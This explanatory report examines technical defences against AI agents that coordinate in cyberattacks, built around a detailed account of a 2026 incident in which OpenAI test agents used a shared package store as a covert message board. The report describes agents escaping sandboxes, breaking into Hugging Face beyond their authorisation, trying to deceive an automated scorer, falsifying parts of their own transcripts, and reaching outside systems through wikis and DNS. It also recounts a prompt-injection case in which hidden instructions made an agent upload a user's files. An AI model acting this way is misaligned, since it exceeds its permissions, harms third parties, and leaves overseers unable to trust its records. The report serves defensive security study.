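# Technical measures against AI agents collaborating in cyberattacks, and their feasibility

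## What counts as AI agents collaborating in a cyberattack?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it act over many steps, for example by running commands or opening web pages. Companies now run such agents in large numbers, and agents that can reach the same files or websites can share information. A group of them may then carry out a cyberattack (an unauthorised intrusion into other people's computer systems) that no member could manage alone. This happened in July 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report calls the incident the first known case of an automated collective of agents attacking without authorisation. Engineers have several ways to prevent or stop such collaboration, from keeping agents on separate computers to reading their messages.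 Which ones can work depends on who runs the agents and whether the agents have a good reason to communicate.

### Three agents and a package store

A software company might have one coding agent repair a payment page, another write tests for a phone app, and a third update old database code. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering article from the developer of the Claude models, describes agents as models "using tools in a loop". The model chooses a tool, such as a command line. Software runs the command and returns the output, which the model reads before choosing again. That software is the harness, which supplies the model's instructions and tools and carries out its actions. The software company is the operator, the organisation that runs the agents and sets their tasks. It probably rents the model from a provider, the company that supplies access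 to it, but one company can be both, as OpenAI was in July 2026.

Each of the three agents works in its own sandbox, a computing environment meant to confine what runs inside it. The operator has also blocked outbound access, the network connections that programs open from inside their environment, with one exception. All three agents may contact a package store, an internal server from which they install ready-made software components so that they don't have to write everything from scratch. The store is a shared service, which several agents use and through which one agent may affect what another sees.

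If the first agent saves a file in the store and the second lists the contents, information has passed between two sandboxes that have no direct connection, even though nobody built the store for that purpose. The agents may not even need to write anything. OpenAI's tests used a similar arrangement, and agents there could notice each other's installations before any of them began to communicate on purpose, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

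An unsanctioned channel is any means by which agents exchange information without their operator's permission. A covert channel is a path that carries information although its designers did not intend it for communication. The two overlap. An agent that emails another agent against the rules uses an unsanctioned channel but not a covert one, because email is meant to carry messages. An agent that spells out a request in folder names, as some of OpenAI's agents did, uses a channel that is both unsanctioned and covert.

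### Where collaboration begins

Agents collaborate when they exchange information or work and the exchange changes what they do. The two coding agents have collaborated, however briefly, if the second reads the first one's file and tries a different command as a result, but not if it carries on as before.

Some researchers use a narrower definition. *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of agent security, defines "malicious collusion" as covert cooperation between two or more agents to get around safety defences or carry out complex malicious objectives. This describes a late stage of collaboration well but fits the beginning poorly, because agents can start communicating openly and for ordinary reasons. In one early note in OpenAI's package store, for example, an agent only asked whether another agent could upload a missing file. A defender who waits for signs of secrecy and malice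 will ignore the early period, when there is least to undo.

Agents can also exchange information without messaging each other. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) defines multi-agent systems to include agents that interact by modifying a shared environment as well as those that communicate directly. An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows why the broader definition matters. Three to eight agents sold the same product, each with the same wholesale price and each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through the public listings.

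Parallel action differs from collaboration, even when it looks coordinated. Agents built on the same model, with similar instructions, tend to make the same choices. When one group of 30 agents came online together to build a game, 18 of them gave their first code branch the same name, which Anthropic attributes to the agents' similarity. So a company that sees 30 near-identical intrusion attempts in a minute cannot conclude that 30 agents are communicating, because they may only be similar.

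This distinction determines which defences are useful. An attacker who starts a thousand unconnected copies of an agent gets a thousand tries, and blocking messages between the copies doesn't reduce that number. Blocking messages helps when the messages contribute to the attack. *GroupGuard* (2026), a proposal for defending groups of agents, describes a well-behaved agent that uses facts to refute two malicious agents when they argue separately. When the two endorse each other's claims, the false consensus misleads their target.

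### Who directs the agents, and who can intervene

Three situations recur in the evidence on agents and cyberattacks, and different people hold the controls in each.

A human attacker may direct the group. The attacker is then the operator, and can't be expected to set up the sandboxes and permissions that a careful operator would. Human attackers directed the agents in GTG-1002, a state-sponsored espionage campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the attackers' software split each intrusion into tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. The provider can intervene by refusing requests and closing accounts, as Anthropic did, and the organisations under attack can defend their own systems. But a provider can monitor only the use of its own models, and it has no account to close if the attacker downloads a model and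 runs it on private machines.

When one operator's agents begin to cooperate without permission, the problem is easier to control, at least in principle, because the operator owns the sandboxes, issues the credentials and can end the runs. If the operator is also the model's provider, it can change the model's training or restrict access to the model. But it may get no warning, because the agents can start cooperating without any person planning it. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) cites earlier research in which covert collusion arose from badly specified rewards, the scores that steer a model during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes its agents' cooperation to training that had taught the models to work together through an approved tool. OpenAI believes that this behaviour carried over to settings without the tool.

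Agents with different owners can also influence one another, and then no single party controls the whole group. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts spaces where people click a button marked "Add Your Agent" and the agents coordinate on a shared message board. Each owner can withdraw only their own agent. The host can delete messages or shut down the board, and a model provider can act against every agent that uses its model, but each of these parties may see too little of the group's activity to know that it should act.

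When agents have different owners, the risk comes partly from misplaced trust. Anthropic gave an agent four sources of information about routes it could not inspect, one of which gave false reports at a fixed rate. The sources overlapped, so contradictions could reveal the false one, but nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of false reports, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while that of the more capable Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Choosing a route is very different from breaking into a server, but an agent that believes whatever its peers report is easy to manipulate into doing either. An attacker could exploit this by placing one hostile agent among other people's agents, which would combine the problem of the directed group with that of separate owners.

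### What cooperation adds to an attack

The most obvious benefit of collaborating is that agents can share what they find. If one of the three coding agents finds a weakness in the package store and leaves a description there, the other two don't have to search for it. The agents can also divide the work. OpenAI saw agents do this without being told to, with some looking for weaknesses, others looking for credentials, and others concentrating on coordination.

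Agents can gain new abilities by sharing credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open a system. Suppose one agent's credential allows it to read customer records and another's allows it to send files outside the company. Neither agent can leak the records alone. If they share credentials, both can, yet an audit that examined each agent separately would pass both. OpenAI draws the same lesson from its incident, warning that agents can combine vulnerabilities, credentials and permissions into routes that a defender will miss by assessing each weakness separately.

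Cooperation also lets an attack continue after the agents that started it have stopped. An agent's run ends when its task or computing budget does, but a file in a shared service remains available to later agents. In OpenAI's incident, a newly started agent took over the work of the one that had opened the message board. METR also found an advantage that a lone agent cannot have. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

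It is unclear how much the coordination helped. METR judged that the group reached milestones that single agents of similar ability probably would not have reached, even if they ran for a very long time. It also cautioned that the difficulty of those milestones is uncertain, that some of the coordination may have been a distraction, and that the agents did not achieve their main aim in the period it examined.

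Anthropic ran a more controlled comparison in defensive work. It set 45 agents to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects, giving each agent its own virtual computer and access to a shared forum, and compared them with agents that searched assigned parts of the code independently. The forum group, running the Claude Mythos Preview model, found 266 vulnerabilities, and the independent agents found 21.

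The gap is smaller than it looks, because the group used about 27 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), against 6.5 million for the independent agents. Roughly half of the group's finds were also outside the core code, to which Anthropic had confined the independent agents. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in vulnerabilities found per token. The two methods had only 12 finds in common, so the group did find vulnerabilities that the independent agents missed. But its agents could choose where to look as well as talk to each other, and the comparison cannot separate those two effects.

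Older evidence supports this. In Anthropic's 2025 study of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so some apparent teamwork is probably just the effect of more computing. Adding agents also doesn't guarantee coordination. In Anthropic's 2026 game-building trials, groups of 80 agents on two earlier Claude models proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code and completed few of them. Newer models did better, and Anthropic predicts that specialisation and coordination will eventually beat uncoordinated search, so it would be unwise to plan defences on the assumption that agents will coordinate as poorly as those on the earlier models did.

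### What a ban on communication would destroy

An operator could try to forbid all contact between agents. This might not hinder the three coding agents much, since their tasks are unrelated, but it would rule out products whose agents need to communicate. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) presents a standard multi-agent design of this kind, in which a coordinating agent hands subtasks to specialists that share a short-term memory.

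Collaboration between AI agents can have large benefits. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several subagents beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test, although such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The 45 agents hunting for vulnerabilities were also doing legitimate work, and a general ban on collaboration would hurt security teams too.

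A lack of communication between agents can even cause harm. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They flooded the system with automated requests, and in one run 2.4 million requests produced 117 accepted jobs. Anthropic suggests a central forum as one possible remedy. In another trial, it told three agents to each rewrite the same program in a different language, without mentioning the other agents. They sabotaged one another, and runs that ended well often did so because the agents exchanged written explanations, agreed a truce and asked a human to step in.

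So the practical distinction is between permitted and unpermitted communication. OpenAI still takes this view after its incident and continues to build systems whose agents communicate on a common task. This distinction is harder to enforce than a ban on all communication between agents, because software has to determine who is communicating and for what purpose.

### Where each measure interrupts an attack

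Six kinds of measure apply at different points. One, limiting permissions, usually follows the rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its present task needs. Another, reading messages, can extend to chain-of-thought monitoring, the automated review of the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. Any measure that relies on alarms also produces false positives, which are alarms raised by harmless activity, and legitimate teamwork between agents is likely to cause them.

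| Measure | Step of an attack that it interrupts | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate agents from each other and from outside networks | First contact between agents, and the route out to a target | Operator |
| Limit permissions | Pooling credentials and using them on other systems | Operator; owner of the target system |
| Restrict and read messages | Passing on discoveries and assigning work | Operator; host of a shared service |
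| Detect groups | Joint action whose separate parts look harmless | Operator; provider; host; target |
| Train or instruct agents to refuse | An agent's decision to join | Provider through training; operator through instructions |
| Stop agents and revoke their access | Further action, and continuation by later agents | Operator for its own agents; provider for its customers' accounts |

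## What happened when isolated agents found each other in 2026?

OpenAI already used several of these measures in the spring of 2026. It ran each agent in its own sandbox, blocked or restricted outbound access, and monitored its research network for intrusions. Each safeguard failed at least once between May and July.

Some of the agents were in training, and others were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to write a working attack on it. The agent proves success by retrieving a flag, which is secret data that the program protects. During these tests, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure its models' full ability. About 95% of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.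 The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

### The first message board

The package store in OpenAI's research network was a self-hosted copy of Artifactory, a commercial product. Agents installed software from it with a shared credential. On May 8 an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that required online documents it could not open. OpenAI reports that the agent searched for a way around the block for a long time, failed, and incidentally left a file in the store. Four days later another agent with a similar problem left the first note asking for a missing file. By May 13 other agents had begun to find such notes and add their own.

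The separation between sandboxes was the first safeguard to fail. The agents defeated it without breaking anything, by using their shared credential to write to the store.

The controls on outbound access failed next. By May 26 agents had reached the internet through the store, partly by using information from the message board. At about the same time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and reaching the internet. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on August 10 that OpenAI's staff did not notice the board for weeks, but OpenAI later said that some of its staff saw the activity about two weeks after the first note. When responders were repairing the store in early July, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

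On June 26 the store's permission checks failed, and agents obtained administrator credentials for it. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network, and responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run. They also recognised that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.

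So the failure on June 27 was one of human judgement. OpenAI does not explain the advice, though scanning a network may have looked like normal behaviour in a hacking test. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

### The repairs and the second board

The agents continued for another week and overloaded the store, which stopped working late on July 4. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone had gained administrator-level control. They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over July 5 and 6 they removed the common credential from new runs, blocked the weak points they had found, and replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the old messages. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7.

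Agents got back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8, when the outbound controls failed again because of a different and previously unknown weakness in the store. The agents had a new message board later that day, at 16:01 according to OpenAI and at about 23:00 according to METR. The two probably define the board's start differently, because METR found that the agent behind it learned to create folders in the store about seven hours before it used a folder name as a message.

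OpenAI's repairs had fixed particular weaknesses in the store, but the outbound controls still depended on the store having no others. The new board didn't depend on a weakness. According to METR, agents could post to it with the minimal permissions they needed to install packages, and the makers of Artifactory did not design it to separate its users' activity. As long as agents shared the store, they would have had a place to leave messages. The research model had also been in training while the first board was active, so deleting the messages could not remove whatever it had learned from using that board.

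Three hours after its first message, the second board had 1,188 messages from 53 agents. The agent that took over from the board's founder sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Other agents set up personal mailboxes and agreed on words for pausing or vetoing each other's plans. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

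But their coordination was often clumsy. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none replied.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 9, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes. OpenAI's outbound controls stopped one of these agents from reaching the internet, but it then got around the controls through the store. Agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The application required no login and gave the agents a base outside OpenAI's network.

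On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that their owners had already carelessly exposed in a public dataset. It posted them to the board, where other agents could use them.

On July 11, Hugging Face's systems for handling uploaded datasets failed to confine a hostile file, and agents obtained internal credentials. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on one of Hugging Face's production servers. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. According to OpenAI, agents executed code on 41 server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

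The attack lost most of its momentum at around 01:30 on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped at once. They included all the agents METR identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why they stopped, but thinks an external process probably killed them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to the package store. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Some of them, which ran on a different internal model, had regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left in the store.

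On July 20, responders linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face after finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation. OpenAI's monitoring had missed the attack and caught separate misbehaviour six days after the attack ended. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

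### How many agents took part, and how anyone knows

A joint investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, found that about 1,200 agents used the main board between July 8 and July 13, sending over 70,000 messages and files. It also found that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

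METR identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them took part, though some may have done so only briefly. The board's users were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. The 90% figure measures how readily agents joined once they were in contact with the group, not how often an isolated agent would look for a group.

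The investigators had unusually good data for these counts. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, and the results suggested that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, after agents had gained the ability to edit it, but METR thinks it unlikely that they changed much.

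METR's findings about the agents' motives are less certain. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only spot-check. The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had given a malicious code change an innocent description, and the AI analysis did not make explicit that this was deceptive. METR did not catch its AI analysts lying, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed.

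OpenAI also limited the investigation. It chose the period from June 26 to July 13, and it and METR agreed to exclude the effectiveness of the safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's response. METR could not run the research model or search OpenAI's systems directly, so what is known about the early notes in May, the decision on June 27 and the events of July 19 comes mainly from OpenAI. The attack has been independently confirmed.

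OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it let METR publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. METR says that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It admits that some of its drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by concern that the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

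### The role of impossible tasks

Most of the agents on the board had tasks that no model could solve. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%). These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

An unsolved task may still be solvable. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the intended weakness, which is more than the share OpenAI's models failed to solve. The figures may differ because the models sometimes retrieved the flag by another route, and OpenAI's scoring did not check how they retrieved it.

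An agent with an impossible task had a reason to keep searching its surroundings, and the package store was one of the few things it could reach. It also had more time to search, because an agent stops once it solves its task but otherwise continues until its computing budget runs out. OpenAI found that participation on the board rose when it allowed agents more reasoning, so it is hard to separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of more time.

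The agents persisted partly because they were mistaken about how they would be scored. Soon after the second board opened, they worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking the target programs. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. OpenAI had no such check. METR concludes that the agents could have received a perfect score by submitting the calculated flags.

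Instead, they began looking for ways to deceive the scorer they imagined. The search led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find the scorer's code or records of earlier tests. METR used AI agents to examine 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. It found signs of interest in the scorer in 97 of them and signs of a wish to help other agents or the group in only 21, although METR did not have time to check these classifications closely.

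The agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One of them reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it, but METR found that such hesitation very rarely changed what agents did.

Removing impossible tasks from ExploitGym would take away one strong incentive to cheat. It wouldn't be enough by itself, because the first notes in May came from ordinary training tasks with missing files. OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that agents can solve every task in the intended way.

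### What the agents needed each other for

Individual agents carried out several of the attack's most important steps, so the involvement of 700 attackers does not by itself show that the attack needed a group. The table compares the evidence for each step.

| What agents achieved | Evidence | Did it need a group? |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the internet in July | Agents did this hours before the first known July message board was active | Probably not |
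| Took control of the virtual machine around a sandbox | Two agents did it independently | No |
| Found Hugging Face credentials | One agent found them after another had asked the board for some; in May an agent had found and used an exposed credential while searching for a missing file | Probably not |
| Ran commands on a Hugging Face server | One agent succeeded after others had shared earlier discoveries and stolen credentials | Unclear |
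| Spread across several clusters in under 13 hours | Agents specialised in different parts of the attack and worked at the same time | Probably, at that speed |
| Learned how the scorer started | Agents left small programs behind that reported to the board after their own runs had ended | Yes |

Even the first row is somewhat uncertain, because an agent working alone in July may have benefited from what the research model learned in training while the first board was active.

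The last row is the clearest example of how agents can benefit from working as a group. OpenAI's software shut each agent down when it submitted its answer, before scoring began, so no agent could observe its own scoring and use what it learned. Agents with little computing budget left volunteered to run the experiment for the others. After many failures, one of them sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer. In a similar experiment, an agent tried to force its own environment to reset and never returned. The others then warned everyone on the board not to try it.

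The milestones that METR lists as probably requiring a group are mostly projects like these, which aimed to cheat the test, and they do not include the break-in at Hugging Face. If OpenAI had managed to stop the agents from communicating through the board, the experiments would have ended and the attack would probably have slowed, but a single persistent agent might still have escaped its sandbox and found a way into another company's systems.

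### Altered records

Some agents altered parts of their own records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which the recorded activity did not match what the agent had done. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot, but METR's AI agents missed several others, and a more skilful alteration would have been harder to detect.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries METR found in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI may mean a different set of logs, or that agents never managed to erase earlier entries, which METR did not see happen either. METR's investigation cannot resolve the disagreement, because METR had not seen OpenAI's report when it published its own and had agreed not to check OpenAI's claims.

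Both organisations found that the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and saw little sign that they wanted to deceive people. METR adds that the preparations for a false entry remained visible in the transcript. A monitor that reads the whole transcript might therefore detect an agent preparing to falsify its record, even if some later entries are unreliable.

### Message boards on public wikis

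OpenAI's agents also left messages outside the package store. On September 4, the researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Willison (2026) summarises their findings in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents working on a test of web research discovered that they could edit public wikis, and spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages there to collaborate on the test.

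Most of the known activity took place on DseWiki, a German site about programming. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports over 15,000 edits during May and June. According to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, the agents used 3,700 different names. The number of agents is uncertain because they chose their own names and one agent could use several. The agents shared test answers and discussed escaping their restricted environment, attacking the wiki and impersonating its moderators.

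These agents didn't have to escape a sandbox to reach the web, because OpenAI had given them access to it. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers consider them a separate group from the agents that attacked Hugging Face for this reason. The restriction that should have kept them from posting on the web failed. Improvised message boards seem to have been common among agents, though. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved in the Hugging Face attack had been building boards of various kinds since at least May, and METR notes reports of similar boards among other companies' agents.

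OpenAI has acknowledged the activity on the German wiki, which confirms the company's link to that site. The earlier evidence was suggestive but incomplete. Some agents signed their pages with names such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone could have chosen those names. Server logs pointed to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but many other companies rent it too.

A public wiki is harder for an operator to watch than its own package store. The Next Web reports that nobody noticed the activity until late August, when Von Arx and Byrd went looking for unauthorised behaviour by AI agents. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI stayed quiet about the activity for weeks. If so, OpenAI knew before the researchers published, and both accounts can be true only if The Next Web means that nobody outside OpenAI had noticed.

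Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that the researchers have since added 10 websites to their account, and that a group of volunteers says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds are only a few posts, and many have not been independently confirmed. The volunteers can read the messages but cannot tell which company ran the agents on most of the new sites. As of September 10, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki and had promised to produce, within weeks, a framework for disclosing similar events.

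## Can agents be cut off from one another?

OpenAI's agents passed notes between sandboxes that had no direct connection, using only the permissions they needed to install software. Preventing this kind of leak was a problem long before AI agents existed. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist, described it in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), when many customers shared one large computer. A customer might give private data to someone else's program and want to be sure the program didn't pass it on to its author.

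Lampson listed ways the program could leak the figures. It could save them in a file or send them to another program, and an operating system can forbid both. It could also hide them in a legitimate output, such as the bill for its services, or send them through a covert channel by varying how heavily it used the computer so that another program could detect the changes.

A program is easy to confine if it can't call any other program, but Lampson thought this restriction impractical. His weaker rule let a confined program call other programs only if they were trustworthy or also confined. OpenAI confined its agents but let them call a package store that was neither trustworthy nor confined.

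### A standard for complete separation

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer supplied an exact standard, called noninterference, in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). Agent A does not interfere with agent B if what A does makes no difference to what B observes. Let w be any sequence of actions by everyone who uses a system, and let w∖A be the same sequence with A's actions deleted. Noninterference holds if, for every possible w,

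observations of B after w = observations of B after w∖A.

The package store clearly failed this test, because any file A saved appeared in the list B saw. Removing A's write permission might not have fixed this. Many package stores keep a local copy of every package requested, so one that A has already installed may reach B faster than one nobody has requested. B can then learn something about A from the download time, even though A only read from the store.

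The result also depends on what counts as an observation. Two agents with separate files and network connections may still share a processor, so heavy work by one can slow the other. A system can pass the test if B's observations include only files and messages, but fail if they also include how long B's work takes.

A research cluster rarely meets the standard, because it exists to let many experiments share a large group of machines. Its agents compete for processors and network capacity, wait in the same queues, fetch data from the same stores and send requests to the same model. In Anthropic's trial with an overloaded job system, agents that could not communicate still ruined one another's work through the queue. An operator could come close to noninterference by giving every agent its own hardware and a fixed share of everything else, but much of that hardware would sit idle.

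A more realistic aim is to leave agents only channels that are too slow and unreliable to be useful. Agents could pass whole programs through the July message board. If they could sense only how busy a machine was, they would struggle to send a program, and would first have to agree on what the signal meant. However, even a slow channel could still carry something as short as a password, and copies of one model tend to make the same choices, which might help them settle on a code without discussing it.

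### Processes, containers and virtual machines

The kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps each process (a running program) out of the others' memory. This separation is limited, because processes that belong to the same user can normally open the same files. A sandbox adds further rules. *Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) describes its goal as a controlled and restricted environment for running code.

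Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a process sandbox of this type. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the agent may read files, may write only inside its workspace, and has no network access by default. This protects the user's computer from the agent but was not designed to keep agents apart. Two agents on the same machine could exchange notes if each were allowed to read the folder the other writes to. In addition, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce it for each command. Malicious instructions or a tired user's click can cause that process to run a command without protection.

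A container gives each agent a private view of files, processes and network connections. But all the containers on a machine normally share one kernel, a very large program, and an agent that exploits a flaw in it can break that separation. Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, runs code in gVisor, a type of container that puts an extra layer between the agent's code and the machine's kernel, and discards the files after each session. OpenAI also gave each run its own container before the July incident, but two agents still gained full control of the virtual machines underneath.

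A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Its isolation depends on the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, because it didn't expect Cowork's users to be able to judge whether a command was safe. The virtual machine contains only the folders the user selects, and passwords stay outside it. Even if an agent gains full control of the virtual machine, two of Cowork's six isolation mechanisms still work because software outside it enforces them.

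The evidence on virtual machines conflicts. Anthropic reports that hypervisors and gVisor have been dependable across its products, and that the part that failed was a network filter its own engineers had written. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who ran trials with GPT 5.6-Cyber, a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.6. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain a capable agent, because it has too many features to attack, including the one that runs a display.

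Both may be right, because Anthropic was describing products in everyday use, where most agents have no reason to attack the hypervisor, whereas the tester was judging sandboxes against an agent built for hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports some evidence from harder conditions. Automated monitors searched transcripts of recent internal tests and found no case in which a model broke out of Anthropic's own sandbox software to reach forbidden outside systems, though they did find faulty sandbox settings that models had used. The monitors could have missed an escape, but the result suggests that a carefully maintained sandbox does better than the off-the-shelf one. Removing features the agent doesn't need, such as the display, should also help.

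Stronger isolation makes agents harder to monitor. Companies asked Anthropic why their security software could not see inside Cowork, and the reason was that the virtual machine isolating the agent also blocked the software. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. An operator who isolates agents in virtual machines therefore has to build in a way to observe them from the start.

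None of these barriers controls what happens at the other end of a permitted connection. Two agents in flawless virtual machines can still leave messages for each other if both can write to the same data store.

### Why blocking the internet leaves agents connected

An internet block checks traffic where it leaves the operator's network, allowing connections to approved destinations and refusing the rest. When one agent writes to an internal data store and another reads from it, no traffic crosses that boundary, so the agents can communicate even when the block works as intended. To prevent this, the operator has to control who can write to the store and who can read what was written.

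An internal service can also undermine the internet block. OpenAI set up its package store so that sandboxes would not have to contact public software sites directly. But the store could connect to places that the agents could not, and the agents used it to get around the outbound controls. Lampson's weaker rule was meant to prevent this kind of failure.

Approving a destination can allow more than intended. Anthropic allowed Cowork to contact Anthropic's own servers, because the product can't function without them. An outside researcher then reported a way to abuse this permission. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The network filter let the files through because they were going to Anthropic's servers.

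Anthropic concluded that approving a destination grants the agent every function available there. It now checks that requests carry the session's own credential, which stops uploads to a stranger's account. The same reasoning applies to communication between agents. If two agents can reach the same file storage service, they may be able to exchange messages through it, even if the operator thinks of it as one harmless address.

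Agents can sometimes write to the web through a service meant for fetching pages. Some of OpenAI's research agents reached the web through a cache with central controls. OpenAI reports that on May 26, agents using this cache found six exposed Hugging Face credentials, used them to create a repository, and set up a small relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July attack. In training, its agents also put messages in the addresses of web pages they requested, and a shared index page displayed those messages to other agents.

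Agents can also reach the outside through traffic that a network needs to run. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent used DNS to reach an outside chatbot. DNS translates website names into numerical addresses, and network administrators often leave it open because so many programs need it.

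### One store and 1,200 agents

About 1,200 agents used the July message board. If n agents can all write to a store and read from it, the store connects n(n − 1)/2 pairs of agents, which is 719,400 pairs for 1,200 agents. The operator makes only 1,200 connections, one between each agent and the store, and each looks sensible by itself.

These are possible exchanges, not actual conversations, and the agents were not all running at once. But an agent can read a stored message after the agent that wrote it has stopped running, so two agents that never overlap still count as a pair, although the later one can't reply.

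Dividing the agents among separate stores reduces the number of pairs that can share discoveries. With 60 stores serving 20 agents each, there are 190 pairs per store and 11,400 in total, 98.4% fewer than if all 1,200 agents shared one store. But 20 agents may be plenty for an attack. The number of pairs is a measure of how far a discovery can spread, and the danger also depends on what the agents in each group can do.

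There are three more thorough ways to change the store.

| Arrangement | Pairs connected through the store | What stays open | Work it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One writable store for everyone | 719,400 | Files, names and any other change that agents can see | None |
| A read-only copy for each agent | 0, if the copies are truly separate | Flaws in the copy's software; the source of the copies; other shared services | Publishing components for other agents; installing anything missing from the copy |
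| Packages fetched in advance, with no store | 0 | Other shared services | Tasks that turn out to need an unforeseen component |
| One store, wiped between runs | 719,400 if all the agents are in one run | Everything that agents exchange during a run | Building on the results of earlier runs |

Giving each agent its own read-only copy of the package store would have closed the path that both of OpenAI's message boards used. Each agent could still install software, but nothing it did to its copy would appear in another agent's. The copies have to be separate because a single read-only store may still reveal which packages other agents have requested. The operator also has to protect the source of the copies, because if agents can alter it, the next set of copies will deliver their messages.

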